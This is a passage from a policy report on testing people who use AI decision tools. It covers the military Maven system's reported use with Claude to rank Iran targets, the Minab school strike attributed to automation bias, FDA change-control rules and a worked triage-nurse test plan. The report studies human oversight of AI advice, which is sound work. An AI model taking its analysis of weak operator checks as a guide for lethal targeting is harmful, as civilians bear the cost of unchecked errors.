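*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes a simulation that may be the closest existing model for such tests. Domain experts assigned pandemic patients to intensive care, a general ward or home while weighing ethical guidelines, their own values and scarce resources. The simulation was meant to measure whether people complied with the software and how much control they felt they had. Testers need both measures because a medic may still feel entirely in control even when their choices have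 moved closer to the tool's recommendations.

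## Maven Smart System: fielding faster than testing

Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding and choosing targets, and American forces used it heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It does in combat much of what the Air Force's experimental planning tools do in a simulator. Officials and journalists have revealed a good deal about how fast it works, but much less about whether its users notice when it is wrong.

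### From a yellow box to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to forces that were recording more drone video than their analysts could watch. Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds, grew out of that project. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes how people use it:

1. The platform puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
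2. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts review the labels.
3. The operator selects a target. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and the operator compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The operator orders the strike and watches the result on the same platform.

Analysts can use a language model to query all this data in ordinary English. A former Maven technology chief said such models can also help interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. Maven has used Claude, made by Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

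An early mistake can go uncorrected through all the later steps. If a building is wrongly listed as a barracks, the algorithm may still rank the available aircraft correctly, and the ranking will look normal to the operator.

### What is established about Iran

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." These statements don't show how many targets the software proposed or how often people rejected its proposals.

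The evidence for the language model's role comes from unnamed sources. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) cites a Washington Post report in which two people familiar with the preparations said Maven, with Claude, produced hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Lyngaas reports that CNN's sources also said Claude flagged potential targets.

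Later accounts give a higher number than the Post's sources, who spoke of hundreds of suggestions. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The Decoder also attributes about 1,000 to the model. That is roughly the number of targets that American forces struck that day. Nobody has published the share of struck targets that the software suggested, or the share that people would have chosen anyway.

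It is unclear how much Maven affected the scale of the campaign, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and what the president orders. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, and Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion, but neither comparison separates Maven's contribution from these other factors.

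### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late October, so most of what is known about the inquiry's findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

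The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, a summary of Bloomberg's findings, reports that walls had separated the school from the compound by about 2017, and that satellite images from the following year showed a football field. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system separate from the targeting database.

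According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the officials complained that some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, this was the form of automation bias in which people assume nothing is wrong because the machine hasn't flagged a problem. The officials also blamed both the rush to finalise targets and the cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. No member of those teams had reviewed the site.

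This does not mean that an AI chose the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the site, but this remains unconfirmed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI independently decided to attack it. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. In March, sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images.

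Palantir told Bloomberg that its job did not include checking the data in Maven or spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing indicated its software had failed. This is compatible with the officials' account. Staff may have counted on a check that the company had never promised. They would then have misunderstood the system, as the Patriot director did when he thought his launchers would wait for another order.

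Testing operators could have revealed such a misunderstanding. Testers would show them a target whose record is years old and ask whether Maven will warn them if the site has changed. Then, in an exercise, testers would plant an outdated record, make a recent satellite image available on the same screen, and count how many operators open the image before approving the target. If the only contrary evidence is in a system operators can't access, as the 2019 note may have been, the fault lies in the data and better judgement by operators won't fix it. Measuring how accurately the software recognises vehicles or buildings would reveal neither problem.

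Palantir has since given Maven a feature that re-reviews intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some. This should help, since software can compare thousands of old records with new images. But it also gives operators more reason to trust the intelligence on an unflagged target, so they may search less carefully for errors the feature misses. Before relying on it, the Pentagon should test operators on outdated records that the software fails to flag.

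The inquiry's report may still become public. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in the House and Senate would force its release to Congress, and negotiators were still working on a final text in October.

### How long did anyone look at a target?

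One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. It is tempting to read this as the time a person had to review each target, but it is only the average interval between them. If $n$ people each spend $H$ hours reviewing $N$ targets, the working time available per target is

$$t = \frac{nH}{N}$$

The Pentagon hasn't published $n$ or $H$ for Iran, and the answer depends heavily on both. CSIS gives staffing figures for two other settings. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people split 1,000 targets between them and worked for 24 hours without a break, each target would get 29 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, each would get 48 hours. Neither calculation describes Iran, where staff had prepared at least some of the targets before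 the first day.

The later figures have the same limitation. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of one every 4.2 minutes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the same total for the first month, which would be one every 3.3 minutes over 30 days.

More direct evidence comes from officials who told Bloomberg, according to Zee News, that preparing a list of proposed targets took staff hours in earlier conflicts, including time spent assessing whether each target fitted the operation's objectives. With Maven, much of the work took minutes. Whether this is alarming depends on which part of the work was cut.

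Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, his figures mean that software that did all the assembling would make the work 33 times faster without shortening the analysis. That would be enough to cut a two-hour task to four minutes. Any greater gain, such as a cut from two hours to two minutes, would require less analysis or faster analysis.

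An anonymous official quoted by CSIS says image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. If these gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold, which exceeds the limit. All these figures are rough and may refer to different tasks, so they can't establish that analysts in Iran checked less. To find out, the Pentagon would need to record how much time people spend examining the evidence before and after they get the tool.

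### What tests are on record

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since, but even a current figure would not show how often analysts correct its labels, or whether they are still 84% accurate after seeing a wrong one.

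People worked with the software in the Army exercises, but the published result concerns how much a small cell could do. CSIS also asserts that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without losing rigour or quality of judgement. It cites the analysts who validate the software's labels, but gives no measurement of how well they do it. It describes no test of how often operators caught wrong recommendations. The Pentagon may have run such tests and kept the results classified.

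Evidence from the field can't substitute for testing before deployment. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia, finds that civilian harm increased after the system was introduced and that there is no evidence the AI reduced it. This contradicts claims that AI has already made targeting safer. It doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because a military can change its targets, tactics and rules at the same time as its software.

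Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, reports that Central Command's chief technology officer publicly credited Maven with helping to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Yet *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon was pressed about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, it said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used. If the Pentagon can't tell which strikes involved AI, it can't calculate how often people overruled the AI's advice.

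### Rules for the weapon and rules for the list

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out tools like Maven because software that suggests where to send a Tomahawk missile is not itself a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame this gap on the flawed assumption that software which only shapes a decision preserves the judgement of the person who makes it. They want the directive to require a named person who is accountable for each engagement involving AI-generated targets, careful human review of every such target at each stage, legal reviews, and logs of the AI's reasoning. The logs would make testing easier, but the review requirement would need testing too, since a log can record that an officer approved a target without showing whether she examined it.

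Other rules and plans concern AI in general:

| Measure | What it calls for | What it leaves open about users | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Tools that only recommend | Update ordered in June 2026, no new text public by early October |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | Adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release | How units should adopt them | In use, but the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations |
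| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Rapid deployment together with assurance | Which office provides the assurance, and with what money | Signed on 5 June |
| Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act | A standard framework for assessing AI models | Whether assessors will test people as well as models | Still to be developed when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote, after the war began |
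| Defense Innovation Unit harness | Comparison of people, AI and both together | Whether users will face wrong advice | Proposals due on 24 March 2026, outcome unclear |

Kane and Chaudhry explain that the January strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the department's own, non-statutory rules on testing, contracting and hiring. The board can't waive the law that requires operational testing of major programmes, but software often falls outside that law. The 2024 guidance on testing operators isn't binding, so a programme can skip it without asking the board. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which secures its future by giving it its own place in the budget but is not evidence of how well people use it.

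The June memorandum defines assurance as making sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A model could meet all four conditions and still mislead an officer who misunderstands what the model checks. Kane and Chaudhry object that the White House required deployment within a month but named no office to provide assurance. The department has meanwhile increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry say its capacity to evaluate them has not grown to match.

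Thirty days is enough for a useful test of users if the cases are ready beforehand. If 100 operators each judge 20 targets, including one planted error, at 12 minutes per target, the test takes four hours per person. Thirty days is far too short, however, to detect skill loss or to learn how operators behave once they are used to a model. Frequent replacement of models is also a problem, because operators who have learned where one model fails may apply that knowledge to a successor that fails elsewhere.

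The Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial technology into the armed forces. According to Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, it wants a "harness", a common system for testing any supplier's AI. Experts would assess workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the system would simulate stress and failing networks. The results would show whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, which the Air Force's published figures for DASH don't show.

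The harness is also meant to attack AI models automatically to see whether an enemy could confuse them. Testers could reuse the wrong outputs from those attacks as planted errors in tests of operators. Proposals were due 24 days after the war began, so the Pentagon was still looking for a way to compare people with and without AI while its staff were choosing targets with Maven.

### The argument over speed

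The case for fielding quickly is serious. The side that decides first in a battle has an advantage. A missile launcher that escapes while staff collate reports may kill people that evening, and those deaths won't appear in a test report. If Cukor's figures are roughly right, the old way of working also left analysts very little time to think. Some faults will only emerge in use, because testers can't imagine everything that happens in a war. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the 30-day rule, say that many barriers to adopting AI were long overdue for removal.

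Operators learn from use only if they find out when they were wrong. A planner who approves an outdated target may never hear what was there. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former directors of the Pentagon's operational testing, support trying out updates with front-line units, but under controlled conditions and in a way that the military can reverse. A wrong strike can't be reversed, so this kind of learning should happen in exercises, or in trials where the software's suggestions don't lead to an attack.

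Human approval is a weaker safeguard than Hegseth's statement implies. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that approval may not be enough to ensure control. Lyngaas explains that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI to make them. Holding commanders responsible doesn't give anyone the time or information to prevent a mistake.

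Schmidt and Guertin argue that less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they don't know. Kane and Chaudhry likewise expect operators to bypass a model whose failures nobody has mapped. But according to the reports from Iran, Maven spread quickly, and the officials' complaint about Minab is that staff trusted it too much. Commanders under pressure may trust a tool before they have test results, which weakens the claim that untested tools will go unused but makes testing more necessary.

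Others doubt that speed is the right goal. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Lawfare argues that AI can magnify old sources of error, including bad data. Suppose, for illustration, that one database entry in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. A force that strikes 100 of the listed targets will probably hit no such building, while one that strikes 13,000 can expect to hit 13 unless people catch the errors. The entry for the school in Minab was wrong before Maven used it, and a slower campaign might have struck the school too, but it would have given people more chances to notice the error.

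Urgency also can't explain the lack of a published test of operators, because there was ample time to run a four-hour test. Central Command was using Maven in 2024, and in November of that year, 15 months before the war, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks.

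## Military and medical device practice compared

In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a diagnostic tool that counts as a medical device. No independent regulator has the same power over targeting software such as Maven. The table compares American practice in the two fields.

| | Medical devices | Military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The manufacturer, or researchers it pays | The programme's testers during design, then a service's operational testers |
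| Who reviews it | The FDA, unless the software is exempt | The Pentagon's testing director, for programmes under that office's oversight |
| Who can block fielding | The FDA, by refusing authorisation | The officials in charge of buying the system; the testing director can report a failure but has no veto |
| Test users | Clinicians who represent the intended users, often about 15 per group | Typical military users, by law, in operational tests of major programmes |
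| Comparison | Confirmed diagnoses, an older product, or clinicians without the tool | The mission's requirements, and in some experiments crews without the tool |
| Wrong advice | No general requirement to include it | No general requirement to include it |
| Publication | A public summary, often with little about users | Selected results, with many details secret |
| Monitoring after fielding | Reports of harm and malfunctions, plus the manufacturer's own checks | Mainly internal inquiries into incidents |

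The military's final testers are independent of the company that sells the system, but they work for the department that wants it. In medicine the seller runs the test, and an outside agency decides whether the results are good enough. A major military programme can legally go into full production even after a bad operational test.

Monitoring is weak in both fields. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) judges the FDA's review of devices before sale to be stronger than its monitoring afterwards, which runs through MAUDE, a database of reports about device problems. A report depends on somebody connecting the harm with the device. If a radiologist accepts a false all-clear, the colleague who later finds the cancer may blame the radiologist and never mention the software. The Pentagon has a more basic problem. It says it can't always tell whether a strike involved AI.

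### Why the practices differ

Hospitals see the same diseases every day, so medical researchers can collect hundreds of old scans with known outcomes and run large trials. The Swedish screening trial enrolled more than 100,000 women in under two years. Armies fight few wars and can't run a randomized trial of airstrikes on that scale. Military testers have to write scenarios, so their results depend on which failures they think to include.

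An enemy will try to defeat a targeting tool, whereas a tumour doesn't adapt to a hospital's diagnostic software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that an adversary will corrupt AI that nobody updates, until it is worse than having none. Accuracy figures for military tools therefore go out of date faster than those for medical devices. As the enemy raises the tool's error rate, the outcome depends increasingly on how many errors the operators catch.

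The Pentagon has good reason to keep its test cases secret. If it published which false targets its crews accept, an opponent would know which decoys to build. That reason doesn't justify hiding the test method. The Pentagon could still publish how many crews took part, how it chose them, how much of the advice was wrong and who graded the decisions.

It is also easier in medicine to find out whether a judgement was correct. A biopsy can usually settle whether a nodule was cancer. After a strike, the evidence may lie under rubble in enemy territory, and no inspection can settle whether the expected harm to civilians was acceptable. Medicine loses some of this advantage when its tools write text. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists applied the same guidelines to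 the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest separating questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, from those on which clinicians can reasonably differ, such as whether the note is complete enough. Military testers could likewise separate whether a target list includes a protected hospital, which has a correct answer, from whether to strike now or keep watching, which may not.

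Liability also gives device makers a much stronger reason to test than it gives defence contractors. An injured patient can sue the doctor, the hospital and often the manufacturer. Under the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A contractor that never tests operators will know about fewer dangers, so it will have less to disclose. However, liability can also discourage device makers from testing, because their records of how often doctors miss the software's errors could be used against them in court.

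### When the model changes after the test

A test of users applies to the version they used, but developers keep changing their models. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a company asks for permission in advance to make specific changes later. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. They are optional, and according to the FDA they have three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
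- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

If the company makes a listed change exactly as the protocol prescribes, and the new version passes, it can release that version without a new submission. It only has to document the change in its quality records. Any other significant change will usually need a new submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) warns that departing from an authorised plan may put the device in breach of federal law.

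In its December 2024 guidance, which it reissued in August 2025, the FDA gave invented examples of changes on both sides of the line:

| Type of change | Allowed without a new submission | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance | Retraining an intensive-care alarm to give fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside an agreed margin | Claiming that the alarm can now predict a crisis before it starts |
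| New inputs or equipment | Running skin-lesion software on two more smartphones that meet the plan's specifications | Adding a heat-sensing camera that the plan didn't mention |
| Use in a subgroup of the original patients | Tuning ventilator advice for patients with a particular condition | Doing the same, but judging the results against a different reference standard from the plan's |

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor. This guards against gradual decline, since five updates that each lowered sensitivity by two points would together lower it by ten. The agency also asks how the company will tell users about changes, whether users can decline an update, and whether the company can restore the old version. None of this applies to exempt decision-support software, whose developers can change it without asking the FDA.

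European manufacturers have less freedom because a significant change can require a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost often leads companies to sell models that never change. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. The proposed reform would add change control plans to device law, though only for changes that the company can foresee.

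### A real update, and what it asks of doctors

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only a CT scan. Version 2, which the manufacturer, IMVARIA, developed under a change control plan, also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath).

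*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include IMVARIA staff, tested both versions of the system on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, but these differences could be due to chance. For version 2 to pass, the results had to rule out a drop of ten percentage points in either measure. The versions agreed on 290 patients, and the published rates imply that the update corrected eight errors and introduced two.

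The update was harmless by this comparison, but the comparison covered only the software's outputs. Doctors may need to reason differently with version 2. Version 1 didn't use lung capacity, so a doctor who saw a borderline result could sensibly become more suspicious if the patient's lung capacity was poor. Version 2 already includes lung capacity, so the same adjustment would count it twice. For the 29 patients without a lung capacity measurement, the software fell back on version 1, and the adjustment would still be right. The doctor therefore needs to know which version produced each result and what information it used.

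### Can an update change users if accuracy stays the same?

An update can do harm because users keep the expectations they formed with the earlier version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust a tool's advice on elderly patients. An update that makes the tool more accurate overall but less reliable for these patients may make the doctor and tool perform worse together.

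An invented example shows how updating an AI tool can make a doctor's decisions worse even when the tool's accuracy stays at 90%. Suppose half of the patients are elderly, and the old version is right for 98% of them and 82% of the others. The doctor accepts all the advice on elderly patients. She checks the rest well enough to catch half the errors without rejecting any correct advice. Her final decisions are right in 98% of elderly cases and 91% of the others, or 94.5% overall. The new version is right for 90% of both groups. If she keeps her old habits, her decisions are right in 90% of elderly cases and 95% of the others, or 92.5% overall. If she learned to check the advice on elderly patients as well as she checks the rest, she would be right in 95% of all cases.

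A company that analysed results by age would notice the drop among elderly patients, and the FDA asks about high-risk subgroups. But a doctor's rule of thumb may depend on something the company doesn't analyse, such as how grainy the image is. A more general check is to take the cases the old version got right and measure the share that the new one also gets right. For Fibresolve this was 220 of 222, so the new version would have contradicted few doctors' expectations.

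Other updates could change behaviour directly. In one FDA example, a company makes its cancer-detection software process images 20% faster, with equivalent accuracy, and needs no new submission. If the software's highlights now appear before the doctor has formed a view, she may defer to them more, as people did in the dermatology experiment when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Rewording explanations could also matter. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which changed explanations altered how accurate and consistent users thought the system was. It also cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse.

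Users may also trust a new model before they have any reason to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reliance on language models was high from the first trial, at 83% in one experiment. Participants adjusted their reliance to match the model's reliability when they learned the right answer after each round. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for years, so the next model update could arrive before she has learned the current version's faults. These studies are only indirect evidence about professionals, but they give no reason to assume that users will adapt on their own.

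Under the FDA's guidance on change plans, companies should consider whether tests on stored data are enough or users need to interact with the device, and how a change might affect usability. But the guidance has no rule requiring them to test with users again. The lesion-detection example described earlier, from the FDA's human factors guidance, even weighs against doing so.

### What a retest could look like

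A retest can be much smaller than the original test because it can focus on what changed. Testers run both versions on archived cases and select those where the outputs differ. They then randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare users' accuracy after right and wrong advice. The cases should include errors the update introduced, to see whether users notice them, and errors common to both versions, to see whether users have become more or less watchful in general. New errors may be so rare that testers have to plant some. At Fibresolve's rate of two in 300, they would need about 4,500 archived patients to find 30.

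Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing a changed system with the version it would replace, on sealed cases that played no part in development. The assessors should not know which version they are grading. Once developers use results from the sealed cases to guide revisions, those cases are no longer independent, and developers need new ones. The amount of evidence should depend on how much harm the change could do, how many patients it affects, how closely clinicians oversee it and how quickly the company can reverse it.

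Abou Mrad and colleagues also warn against letting another AI model grade the changes. In one study they cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to an AI grader, but also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

### Replacing models in defence

The Pentagon used to upgrade software in large blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. Shanahan expects AI updates "in hours and days, not months and years". The department aims to field new frontier models within 30 days of release. This goes further than the retraining in most of the FDA's examples, because the new model may come from another company, and its mistakes and explanations may differ from those of the old one. A medical company could hardly get advance permission to switch to whichever model is best next month, since the FDA wants specific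 changes that the company can verify.

Shanahan suggests that trained people in front-line units could test updates during a war, instead of sending every update back to a central facility. They would know the local conditions, but they would be testing a tool that their own commander wants to use that day. An outside office could reduce this conflict of interest by supplying the test cases and setting the pass mark beforehand.

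Testing every update on users would still be impractical. The test of 100 operators described earlier takes 400 hours of their time, which is reasonable for a new model but impossible for daily updates. A military change plan could require an automatic comparison of outputs for every update, and a user test only when many errors occur on different cases than before, the display or explanations have changed, or a different model has replaced the old one. If the enemy has found a way to fool the current version, waiting for a user test may be more dangerous than updating without one. In that case a unit could install the update first, tell operators which of its outputs have not been tested with users, and keep the old version ready.

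### Testing the person and the tool as one system

If behaviour can change without a change in accuracy, it makes sense to treat the operator as part of the system under test. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, make this case with a simulation in which a drone scans roads for mines and an unmanned ground vehicle then tries to reach its destination. The AI classifies roads faster than the human does, but its accuracy varies much more with the terrain.

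Singh and Szajnfarber kept the technical performance of the AI constant and changed only how the human and the AI worked together. In one arrangement the human approved the AI's classifications, in another the AI could overrule the human, and in a third each took the terrain that suited them. The arrangement significantly affected travel time and risk, and its effect depended on the environment. The results of some combinations fell outside the range between the human alone and the AI alone, so testing each separately would not have predicted them. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others.

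The humans were simulated too, which limits the findings because real soldiers may behave differently. In one arrangement, for example, the simulated human demanded less confidence from the AI after each correct answer and 20% more after hitting a mine. Testers can use a simulation to choose which arrangements to try with people, but they still need to run those trials.

DARPA's dogfighting software easily beat a human pilot in simulation, according to CNAS researcher Josh Wallin in Air & Space Forces Magazine. It did not perform the same way in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. Pilots often switched it off because of the same unusual manoeuvres that had excited its developers. Wallin concludes that developers need to involve operators well before operational testing. The pilots may have been right to intervene, so a tester would have to ask whether each manoeuvre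 was dangerous or merely unfamiliar.

A joint score can still be high when a passive user relies on an excellent tool, so testers who use one should keep reporting accuracy after right advice and after wrong advice separately.

### Which practices could cross over

The Pentagon could adopt change control plans with few legal obstacles, since it already writes the contracts and can make a retest a condition of each update. It could also use crossover reader studies, as medicine does. Neither practice would require it to publish secret information.

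Medicine could adopt the military practice of having someone other than the seller test a product. Hospitals that plan to buy the same tool could share the cost of an independent user test, with cases the manufacturer has never seen. They could also ask clinicians to predict what the tool will do in unfamiliar situations, as testers could have asked Patriot crews. The FDA can't make doctors pass such a test, but a hospital can require them to pass it before they use the tool.

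Large randomised trials with real outcomes will mostly remain a medical method. Combat offers too few comparable cases, and commanders won't withhold a tool they believe in from half of their units during a war. Militaries also won't publish their results in full as long as an enemy can exploit them.

Shanahan's local testing would also work badly in most hospitals. With five cancers per 1,000 women, a clinic that reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 25 cancers. If an update made its radiologists miss three more of them, the clinic couldn't distinguish that from an unlucky year. Detecting the change would require pooling results across many clinics.

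## A worked test plan

This example plan tests an invented tool for a hospital's emergency department. Figures without a named source are assumptions. The tool reads each arriving patient's notes, vital signs and history, and puts a red flag beside anyone it rates as urgent. A triage nurse then decides who sees a doctor at once and who can wait. An army could adapt the plan for software that flags urgent intelligence reports, with analysts in place of nurses.

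### Three groups and one working day

Testers recruit ordinary triage nurses, both new and experienced, and randomly assign them to three groups:

- The no-tool group sees the patients' records without flags.
- The product group uses the tool exactly as the hospital will install it, with the flags visible from the start.
- The two-stage group decides about each patient without the flags, then sees them and decides again.

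The product group needs the final version of the screen, because small changes in presentation can alter decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested different formats of advice from the same AI on 228 American critical care physicians. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best options in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who saw a list of treatments to avoid. The researchers had thought less prescriptive advice might protect physicians' reasoning, so a developer can't safely guess which screen is better.

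The day runs as follows:

1. Every nurse judges 20 patients unaided, as a baseline.
2. The product and two-stage groups get the training that the hospital plans to give its staff, and no more.
3. Every nurse judges 140 archived patients, 28 of them urgent. For the groups with the tool, the advice is wrong on seven.
4. The tool goes offline without warning, and all three groups judge 20 new patients unaided.
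5. Testers interview the nurses and explain the experiment.

At two minutes per patient, the 180 decisions take six hours, and training and interviews add about an hour. Two minutes is realistic for a short case, since the physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds.

The 140 patients come in four blocks of 35, in random order. Nurses have either 45 seconds or three minutes per patient, and either a queue of four or a queue of twelve with telephone interruptions. Testers vary the time limit and the queue separately because a nurse with plenty of time for each patient can still lose track of a long queue. The two-stage group gets the same total time per patient as the other groups, because extra time could otherwise explain a better result.

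Seven errors in 140 cases match the tool's assumed error rate of 5%. The tool fails to flag an urgent patient in four of them and flags someone who can wait in the other three. Testers draw each nurse's errors from a pool of 40 mistakes that the tool made during development. If every nurse saw the same seven, the result would depend heavily on how hard those seven were to spot. Each nurse has a counterpart in each of the other two groups who sees the same patients in the same order.

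Before the test, a panel of experienced doctors decides which patients are urgent, using the patients' records and later outcomes but without seeing the flags. Sivaraman and colleagues took the same precaution with their panel of five specialists. The test includes plenty of difficult patients because, across the 6,928 patient records in their study, the AI's recommendations appeared better than the original clinicians' decisions, but this advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

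### A measure for each component

| What testers want to know | Main measure |
|---|---|
| Can nurses form a view without the advice? | Accuracy of the two-stage group's first decisions, with a one-line reason for each, compared with the no-tool group |
| Do they catch wrong advice? | Relative self-reliance, reported beside relative AI reliance |
| Do they consider options the tool didn't offer? | How often they propose an action that the panel considers best but the tool can't suggest, with and without the tool |
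| Do they have the time and authority to disagree? | Errors caught at each time limit and workload, and how often they stand by a correct override when a senior doctor questions it |
| Can they still do the work alone? | Change in accuracy from the baseline to the final unaided session, compared between groups |

The comparison in the top row can reveal a problem that the two-stage protocol would otherwise hide. If nurses in the two-stage group are right on 78% of patients before seeing the flags, and nurses in the no-tool group are right on 84%, the two-stage group is probably trying less hard because they know they will see the flags.

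A flag offers only two choices, but the best action may be a third, such as repeating a doubtful blood pressure reading, so the screen should include a button for "I need more information". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy earns a reward. If the panel wanted more information about certain patients, and nurses with the tool press the button less often for those patients than nurses without it, the flags may be leading nurses to decide too early.

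Testers should also record how soon the nurse wants each patient seen, because people often follow advice partway. When a single recommendation was poor, many physicians in the sepsis experiment chose a treatment one step away from it, and these choices were much more likely than more distant ones to be among the best. A record of "accepted" or "rejected" would have missed this. In triage, a nurse who wanted to send an unflagged patient straight in might settle for a ten-minute wait, which is a smaller concession than an hour's wait.

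To test the effect of authority, testers have an actor play a senior doctor who asks the nurse why she has overruled the software. They can add questions like those in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which asked participants in a 50-task experiment whether they felt pressure from the AI and whether they thought it was responsible for the outcome. A nurse who answers yes to both may need clearer instructions from her employer more than she needs a better screen design.

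The final unaided session comes too soon to detect skill loss, but it can show whether nurses struggle in the first half-hour of an outage.

### How many nurses the test needs

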